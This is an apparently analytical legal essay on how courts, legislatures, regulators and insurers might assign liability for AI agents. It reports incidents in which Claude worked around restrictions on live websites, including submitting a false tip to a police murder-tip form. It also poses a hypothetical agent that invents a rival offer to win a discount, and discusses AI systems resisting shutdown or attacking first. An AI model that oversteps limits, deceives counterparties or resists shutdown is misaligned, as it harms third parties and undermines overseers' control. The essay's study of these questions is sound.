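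A second failure is capture, in which the companies a law regulates gain control of its content. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy act. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative, and legislators hurried to pass a statute before voters could approve it. Industry lobbyists worked for favourable definitions and exemptions. Large companies could also absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals. Dickinson concedes that the act still gave users meaningful new rights, so his example shows influence more clearly than capture. It also shows that one determined outsider could force the legislature to act, whereas getting a court to act would be harder without a suitable plaintiff and a legal claim.

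Old statutes can also govern situations that their drafters never considered. Dickinson gives the example of the CFAA, which on one reading made it a crime for employees to check personal email at work. He presents this as a failure of legislation, but courts share the blame. Appeal courts disagreed for years about the meaning of "exceeds authorized access", until the Supreme Court chose the narrow reading in *Van Buren* by six votes to three.

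In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, proposed letting courts treat an outdated statute as they treat an outdated precedent. A judge who found that a statute no longer fitted the surrounding law could revise it or refuse to apply it, and the legislature could respond by enacting it again. Those who benefit from the old text would then have to persuade the legislature to restore it. Calabresi argued that judges already updated statutes covertly, through strained interpretations.

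Under Calabresi's proposal, the Ninth Circuit could have declared that the 1986 law did not suit AI agents and written a better rule on permission. The panel instead relied on its reading of "access" and on the rule of lenity. Calabresi's method would have been more candid but clearly less democratic, because a judge cannot easily tell whether a legislature has neglected a statute or is content with it. American courts have not openly claimed the power he described.

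### Nine months in court, nine months in Sacramento

Legislatures are not always slower than courts, despite their reputation. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took 262 days from introduction to enactment, according to the dates in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 316* (2025). Amazon's suit against Perplexity took 273 days from complaint to appeal ruling.

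| Process | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, complaint to appeal ruling | November 2025 | August 2026 | 9 months |
| *Zeran v. America Online*, complaint to appeal ruling | April 1996 | November 1997 | 19 months |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, complaint to first appeal ruling | February 2023 | None by December 2026 | More than 45 months |
| AB 316, introduction to taking effect | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
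| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafting to adoption by most states | 1997 | 2001 | About 4 years |
| EU Directive 2024/2853, proposal to application | September 2022 | December 2026 | 50 months |

Both nine-month figures come from unusually favourable conditions. Amazon's case reached the Ninth Circuit early because it involved a preliminary injunction, and the ruling was narrow. AB 316 is one short provision whose basic idea attracted little opposition. Harder questions take longer in both courts and legislatures. The uniform act took another two decades to reach its forty-ninth state, Illinois, in 2021.

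AI developers release new models faster than courts or legislatures make rules. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 4 that May and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, an average of about five months apart. Even the two fastest processes in the table took longer than that. *Mobley* has continued through several model generations without an appeal. Because neither courts nor legislatures can keep pace, a rule's dependence on one product's design matters more than a few months' difference in speed between them.

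### California's ban on blaming the machine

AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It defines AI broadly and does not mention chatbots, browsers or any other specific design, so it should stay applicable longer than most technology laws. In this respect it resembles the general rules that Dickinson prefers.

California's legislature acted before the problem had really arisen. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case of a defendant winning with such a defence. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to "wait decades for litigation to unfold" before the point was clear. A court could not have acted so early, because it would have had to wait for a defendant to raise the argument.

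The committee's only example of an attempt was the Air Canada case. The committee quoted a BBC report that attributed the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but the words were the tribunal member's. The ruling was a small-claims decision with no binding force on other courts, yet it helped justify a statute that every court applying California law must follow. It probably did not change the outcome, since few people defended the practice that the bill banned. But it shows that a legislature can rely on a well-known case without examining it as an opposing lawyer would.

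Interest groups influenced the text of AB 316 and arguably improved it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet feared that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the changes 78 to 0.

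The resulting law is modest. Supporters at the University of San Diego (2025) told the governor that it clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Injured people still have to prove every part of their claim, and the statute leaves courts to decide how the developer, the deployer and the user should divide the loss.

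### Bans on AI personhood

According to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), three other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Tennessee as a fourth, but Rost lists its bill as pending. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban 94 to 2 in March 2026. In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a ban that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

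Some sponsors want to keep companies from shifting blame to their software. Others object to the idea of rights for machines. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Elected legislatures are a proper place to decide who should have rights. They have less authority over factual questions, such as whether an AI system could be conscious. Ohio's bill would permanently declare that none could be. Rights and consciousness are also separate questions, since companies are legal persons without being conscious.

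The bans have little effect on liability today, because courts have shown no sign of accepting AI systems as defendants, but they could have a greater effect on later choices. None of the laws and bills that Rost examined has an expiry date or requires a review, and none distinguishes between current AI systems and future ones. He suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. That would keep companies answerable in the meantime, and a later legislature would not need a majority for repeal.

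The bills also show that statutes can spread much as precedents do. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all copied Utah's definitions and its list of 11 kinds of non-persons, rather than independently reaching the same answer about AI. Washington's bill responded to a local vote that gave legal rights to a river, and it listed AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases. A court may eventually review Utah's law, which an animal-rights organisation has challenged as a breach of the separation of powers.

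### The withdrawn directive and the federal drafts

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

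In the United States, much of the argument is about whether Congress or the state legislatures should act. Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law on the same subject, including contract, agency and injury law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

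Members of Congress have proposed narrower versions since then. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would stop states from regulating "the development of AI models" for three years. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The ban on state regulation probably wouldn't cover a dispute over an unwanted purchase, but it would cover a state rule on how developers must train their models. The time limit would make Congress reconsider the question, though developers could release several generations of models in those three years while states tried few rules of their own.

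*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care would settle one element of a negligence claim for the whole country, but judges would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Other proposals deal with lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. It would settle for every state whether AI systems are products, a question that one trial judge faced in *Garcia*. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft proposal to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Later that month, *New York enacts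 ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The federal government has taken one step specifically on AI agents. According to Baker McKenzie, a June 2026 executive order told prosecutors to prioritize AI-enabled hacking, including the use of AI agents to access data unlawfully. The order does not define unlawful access, so prosecutors must rely on existing statutes and court interpretations of them. In the western states, those interpretations now include the Ninth Circuit's holding on who counts as accessing a website.

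States have meanwhile passed many AI laws, but mostly on subjects other than AI agents. New York's October statute bans certain features of companion chatbots for children. An Illinois law from July covers catastrophic risks from the largest models and follows earlier laws in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). When states copy each other in this way, they can make the law consistent without Congress, but these laws don't address most of the questions about contracts and authority that AI agents raise.

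### The law-reform bodies

Besides courts and legislatures, private and semi-official bodies draft law for others to adopt. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act under an older name, is the most likely source of a new model statute on contracts made by AI agents, but it did not appear to be writing one in early 2026. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced drafting committees on fraudulent property deeds and on who keeps pets after a divorce. The commission's list of *Study Committees* that spring included one on state governments' use of AI but none on AI agents.

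Even if the process started promptly, it would not produce law soon. A study committee first recommends whether to proceed, a drafting committee then writes the text, and at least 20 states must vote for it at an annual meeting. Each legislature then decides whether to enact it. This slow procedure lets many states criticize a draft before any of them adopts it, a review that the copied personhood bills did not receive.

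The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project in 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI. Judges may turn to such principles when they have few precedents, so a clear set could influence the first appellate rulings. The principles could also preserve early mistakes if the drafters treat a few trial-court orders as the emerging rule.

### Regulators who make law case by case

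The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) combines features of courts and legislatures. Its privacy policy comes largely from individual cases, which it brings under a broad statute Congress gave it against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Most of these cases end in settlements, which do not bind other companies. In 2014 the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the settlements nevertheless work like common law, because companies' lawyers study them to learn what the agency will accept.

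This method gives a regulator more control than a judge has, because the FTC can investigate an industry and choose its first target, while a judge waits for disputes. But companies that settle do not test the agency's theory in court, so a weak theory can guide an industry for years. The choice of targets may also change after an election. Dickinson cites research finding that FTC policy followed changes in the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

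*Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* suggests that the FTC's two main powers may have become locked in to different degrees. Deception covers misleading claims, such as a promise in a privacy policy that the company breaks. Unfairness covers practices that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The essay argues that the agency's careful, years-long development of its deception cases may now confine it to small steps. Political opposition had held back its unfairness power, so fewer precedents constrained the agency when it turned to harmful uses of algorithms, a shift that became possible only under a new commissioner.

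The difference between deception and unfairness would matter for a shopping assistant that secretly favours sellers who pay its developer. If the developer had advertised impartial advice, the FTC could bring a conventional deception case. If it had promised nothing, the agency could still argue that hiding the payments was misleading, or rely on unfairness and show that customers paid more without being able to find out why. A company could avoid a ruling based only on broken promises by promising less. An unfairness ruling would be harder to avoid, but the next commissioners might not pursue the theory.

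State attorneys general have similar powers. In October 2026, according to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. They didn't need a new AI statute to bring the case. If OpenAI settles, the terms could change how it designs ChatGPT for users everywhere, without a judge ruling on the claims or a legislature voting on the new rules.

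## Whether today's rulings fit more capable agents

Courts have so far ruled on AI under four factual assumptions: a user directs each task, somebody could have foreseen the harm, investigators can trace the act to a person or company, and that person or company can pay. The Ninth Circuit relied on the user's direction when it called Perplexity's assistant a tool, though it left room for a different result if a developer had more control. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* could ask what the programmer knew because one man had typed in the price. In *Moffatt* the false statement was on the airline's own website, so its source was clear, and Tesla is large enough to pay a $243 million verdict.

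### Three agents in one shop

The owner of a bicycle shop might use AI agents in three ways. She tells a step-by-step agent to open a supplier's page, put 20 tyres in the basket and pay, and it waits for her after each step. On Monday she tells a week-long agent to cut the shop's supply costs, then leaves it alone until Friday. A managing agent runs all her purchasing on a budget of $20,000 a month and hires other companies' AI agents to find and negotiate with suppliers.

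Suppose that in each case the software falsely tells a tyre supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price, and the supplier gives the shop an $8,000 discount.

| Assumption | Step-by-step agent | Week-long agent | Managing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user directs each task | True | True only of the overall goal | Mostly false, because software assigns the tasks |
| Somebody could foresee the harm | The owner could | Only the general kind of harm | Only the general kind of harm |
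| Investigators can trace the act | Yes | Yes, if the logs survive | Only if every company involved kept records |
| The responsible party can pay | Usually | Usually, unless the loss is large | Uncertain |

If the owner dictated the message to the step-by-step agent, she lied, and the case is easy under existing law. The week-long agent, however, made up the competing offer by itself. A court could still treat the message as hers, since she set the goal and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes users responsible for their electronic agents. But fraud generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and neither she nor the developer knew about the message.

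If an employee had told the same lie to get the discount, the shop would normally be liable for the fraud. When an AI agent tells it, the supplier may have to prove that somebody was careless, so the owner may have reduced her legal risk by replacing an employee with software. Kolt quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by making that substitution.

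In the managing agent's case, the lie comes from software built by another company, which the owner has never heard of. Under ordinary agency law, a legal agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software cannot bear that responsibility, so the supplier has to seek compensation from the owner or one of the companies involved. A court that held the owner responsible because she "directed" the lie would be relying on a fiction, although it might have other good reasons to make her pay.

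The assumption about foreseeability holds up better. Nobody could have predicted this particular lie, but human negotiators often invent rival offers, so the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer can also foresee how often harm will occur. At the rate assumed earlier for the dental practice, one wrongful deletion per two million tasks, a developer whose agents perform ten million tasks a day should expect about five a day. Kolt nevertheless questions whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so unpredictable and outsiders know so little about them. That doubt is strongest for a rare, very large loss that no test has revealed.

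Tracing an act should be easier with software than with people, because an AI agent can automatically record everything it does. But it gets harder when many companies are involved. If each hand-off between agents leaves a usable record 95 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, a chain of ten hand-offs is fully documented only about 60 percent of the time. Kolt discusses proposals for compulsory logs, continuous monitoring, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved. A log of the software's actions is better evidence than its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision.

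The shop could probably repay $8,000. If the managing agent's negotiators told the same lie to 100 suppliers in an afternoon, the claims would total $800,000, and the shop would be bankrupt. The company that operates the negotiators may also have few assets, since almost anyone can set up a limited company with little money in it. Defendants who cannot pay are an old problem in tort law, but fast software lets a very small business cause much larger losses.

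### Who acted in the October 2026 incidents

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, had acted on live websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents during testing and internal work, some on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. In most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it has notified each agency.

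The best-known incident involved the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had a model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The website's records show the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

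No outside user gave the model an instruction, but Anthropic built it, deployed it and gave it the task. A court would trace the act to Anthropic whether it treated the model as a tool, a product or something like a legal agent. The incident is therefore weak evidence of a gap in existing law.

No person decided to send the tip, however. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, similarly says that nobody had specifically authorised what OpenAI and Anthropic models did in three earlier incidents. The lack of a human decision matters for offences that require knowledge. A person who sends police a false report generally commits a crime only if she knows it is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew about this one. It matters much less for negligence, because a company that tells a model to invent and perform tasks on random live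 pages can foresee that some of those pages will have forms that real people read.

The same facts would be harder to judge if different companies had trained and used the model. Suppose a marketing firm had rented it and given it the same open-ended instruction. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the firm might count as the visitor to the police website, since it directed the tool. But the model's tendency to work around restrictions would still come from the developer's training. If the tip had led detectives to pursue an innocent man, he could plausibly accuse the firm of instructing the model carelessly and the developer of training it carelessly.

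The police traced the tip only because the developer told them about it. The developer did so on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the form, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for one group of incidents, missed a case, and later widened the search to about 481 million, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

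The October disclosures may also affect how later cases treat foreseeability. A developer can no longer easily claim that nobody could have expected a model to work around a restriction, because a leading company has published a report on that behavior. A claimant could quote the report against Anthropic itself, and Ramakrishnan warned that this kind of risk discourages disclosure.

### Liability graded by autonomy

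One response to more independent software is to move liability from the user to the developer as the user's control decreases. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels based on how broad the software's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can reach other systems. At levels 1 and 2, the user oversees narrow tasks and bears most of the liability. Responsibility begins to shift at levels 3 and 4, and the developer bears more of it at level 5, where the software acts with minimal human intervention. The bicycle shop's step-by-step agent would be near the bottom of this scale and its managing agent at the top.

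Interface's brief uses British law on self-driving vehicles as its model. Under a 2024 statute, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The British government must also authorise such vehicles before they go on the road. AI agents have no equivalent approval, so Interface thinks users should choose one more carefully than the owner of an approved car has to. It acknowledges that Britain had no practical experience of the statute when the brief came out.

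Interface recognises that its scale could reward carelessness. If less control always meant less liability, the shop owner could protect herself by not supervising the software. Interface would therefore leave each side with some liability. Kolt quotes a similar warning about agency law, that operators of AI programs might avoid liability by failing to control them.

Courts would also struggle to decide an agent's level. Interface concedes that researchers have no reliable measure of autonomy. And the level can change within a day if the shop owner approves every purchase in the morning and lets the same software run unattended in the afternoon. A court would have to classify how she was using the agent when the harm occurred, not the product as a whole. Developers who knew this might add approval buttons that users click without reading, mainly to move liability back to those users.

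Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. In the tyre example, the developer could train its software not to invent rival offers, and the owner could insist on reading messages to suppliers. This test needs no scale, but because it considers resources, it would make a rich developer pay where a poor one would not. Kolt also warns against requiring more care from specialised agents than from general ones, because wealthy developers might then leave specialised products to companies less able to make them safe.

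### Duties and rights for the software

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors would place legal duties directly on AI agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of important laws, even when a user or an official orders them to. They are especially concerned about governments, because an official can refuse an illegal order, while software designed only to obey would comply. Under their proposal, an AI agent could have legal duties without having rights or being a legal person.

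Such duties could help with the lie about tyre prices. A court would ask whether the statement would have been fraud if a person had made it with the same information. If so, the agent would have broken its duty, and a statute could make the user or the developer pay without proof that any human knew of the lie. An agent designed to follow the law might also not have sent the police a false tip.

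However, many laws are hard to follow mechanically. Terms such as "reasonable" require judgement, and an agent that negotiates across borders may face conflicting rules. An agent that refused everything of doubtful legality would be of little use to the shop, since ordinary business involves many small legal uncertainties. A legal duty also does not guarantee that training works. Fortune reports that Anthropic responded to the October incidents with changes to training that it says will "reduce the likelihood" of more misbehaviour, which is a more modest aim than ruling it out.

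Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would let future AI systems with their own goals make contracts, own property and sue for certain injuries. Their main concern is conflict between such systems and humans. A system that humans can switch off or retrain at any time has little to lose by attacking first, and humans who expect this have a reason to strike first. Enforceable contracts would give both sides a continuing benefit from peace.

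A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a system can gain 40 by stealing once, after which nobody trades with it again, or 5 from each honest deal. After each deal there is a 90 percent chance of another one. The honest deals are then worth

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50

on average, so honesty pays. Without enforceable contracts the honest deals might be worth nothing, and theft would pay. But if the chance of another deal falls to 80 percent, because the system needs people less, the honest deals are worth only 25 and theft pays again. The argument is therefore weakest for systems so capable that they gain little from trading with humans.

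An AI agent with its own money could also compensate the tyre supplier. But Kolt warns that designing agents to care about their own money, so that fines could deter them, would create a conflict of interest with the people they work for, and that designing them to value freedom would give them a reason to resist being switched off. Developers might also give an agent a small account and then argue that injured people should seek compensation only from that account. The states that have banned AI personhood would have to repeal or amend those laws before trying this.

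### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance deals with the assumption that somebody can pay. Under a 2018 British statute, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim of an accident first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Interface suggests a similar scheme for AI agents. The tyre supplier could claim from the shop's insurer without finding out which company's software produced the lie. The insurer, which has more money and experience, would investigate instead.

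Users could also learn about risk from the premium. If wrongful deletions cost 2.5 cents per task on average, as assumed for the dental practice, a business that runs 100,000 tasks a year should pay about $2,500 for that risk, plus the insurer's costs and profit. An agent that asks before deleting would be cheaper to insure.

Insurers do not yet know how often AI agents cause losses, and some have been excluding AI from business policies instead of pricing it. Car accidents are mostly independent of one another, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its annual losses fairly well. But a faulty update to one popular model could make thousands of customers' agents commit the same error on the same day. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. A 1957 statute requires operators to carry insurance and caps their total liability, so victims depend on Congress for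 compensation beyond the cap. A similar cap for AI developers would make insurance easier to buy, but it would also weaken their incentive to prevent the largest losses.

### Six ways to keep a rule open to revision

Any of these proposals could become outdated. A five-level scale written for today's products might survive for decades because insurers used it and people had written it into contracts. Judges and legislators have several ways to make a rule easier to change, and each depends on somebody acting.

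| Device | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow holding | The judges in the first case | Companies with slightly different products get no answer |
| Rebuttable presumption | The party that wants to escape it, by producing evidence | A dispute over the facts in each case |
| Overruling | The court that made the rule, or a higher one | Losses for people who relied on the old rule |
| Legislative override | A majority of the legislature | Political effort, and lobbying over the new text |
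| Expiry date | The legislature, if it wants to keep the rule | Uncertainty as the date approaches |
| Scheduled review | The body that writes the review, then the legislature | Wasted work if nobody acts on it |

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled narrowly in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about a police officer's text messages on a city pager. The Court assumed that the officer had some right to privacy in the messages but upheld the search as reasonable. It explained that a broad ruling could be a mistake before the technology's role in society was clear. When the Court considered searches of arrested people's phones four years later, it did not have to work around a sweeping rule about electronic messages. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in *Quon* that lower courts would treat the opinion's hints as guidance anyway, and the history of *Zeran* supports his worry.

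A rebuttable presumption holds until somebody disproves it. A court might presume that a user directed whatever her AI agent did, but let her show that the agent chose the act itself. The presumption would nearly always hold for a step-by-step agent and often fail for a managing agent, so outcomes could change with the technology without a change in the rule. However, the user would need the developer's records to rebut it. Rebuttal has also been difficult in American securities cases, where courts have presumed since 1988 that investors relied on a company's public statements when they bought its shares. Defendants may disprove this, but in 2014 Justice Clarence Thomas complained that they almost never could.

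Overruling worked for taxes on internet shopping, but slowly. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence in the state. The Court kept that requirement in *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), partly because the mail-order industry had come to rely on it. Online retail then made the rule far more expensive for states, and the Court overruled it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), by five votes to four. In a clear sign of lock-in, Chief Justice John Roberts agreed in his dissent that the 1967 decision was wrong but wanted to leave the correction to Congress.

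Congress overrode the Supreme Court more quickly in a dispute over equal pay. In May 2007 the Court held that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had complained too late because the time limit ran from the original decisions about her pay. An earlier bill failed in the Senate, but Congress changed the rule in January 2009, soon after an election had brought in a new Congress and president. A dispute about which computer contacts a website is unlikely to attract as much political attention.

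Expiry dates often fail because renewing a rule is easier than reconsidering it. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years to protect a young industry. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, when the industry was well established. The deadlines forced Congress to vote, but each time the companies and customers who benefited from the ban had a strong interest in keeping it.

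Scheduled review has worked in the European Union, but slowly. The 1985 product liability directive required the European Commission to report on it every five years. The Commission published five reports between 1995 and 2018, and the last helped lead to the 2024 directive that covers software, 39 years after the original. At the recent pace of one major release about every five months, a developer could release 12 generations of a model in the five years between reports.

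### The value of a settled rule

Easy revision has a serious disadvantage, because people rely on precedent to plan. Suppose an insurer is pricing cover for the bicycle shop. It expects to pay $1,000 a year under the current rule and $3,000 under a rival rule that some judges prefer. If there is a 20 percent chance that courts will switch, the expected cost is

0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $1,400,

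so the shop pays at least $400 extra because the law might change, even if it never does. Uncertain law can also discourage settlements. A supplier who knows that she will lose under a firm rule accepts a modest offer, while one who hopes for a new rule may go to trial. Large companies can afford to keep testing a rule that courts are willing to reopen, so flexibility may help Galanter's repeat players more than it helps the shop.

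Fairness is another reason for stability. Two suppliers who lost $8,000 to the same kind of lie should not get different results because one sued a year later. Judge-made law makes this problem worse because a new ruling usually applies to past conduct too. The South Dakota tax statute in *Wayfair* reduced the unfairness by applying only to later sales. An expiry date is also easier to plan around than a sudden overruling, because everyone knows the date from the start.

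The argument for stability assumes that keeping a rule makes outcomes predictable. That is true of the step-by-step agent, because the facts of the next case will resemble those of the last, but less true of the managing agent. Even if courts never reconsidered the rule that treats the user as the one acting, the shop owner couldn't tell whether a judge would apply it to software engaged by other software or distinguish the precedent. She would benefit more if courts specified which facts the rule depended on. But for a question such as whether an AI agent's click can form a contract, businesses mainly need one lasting answer, and frequent revision would do more harm than a slightly imperfect rule.
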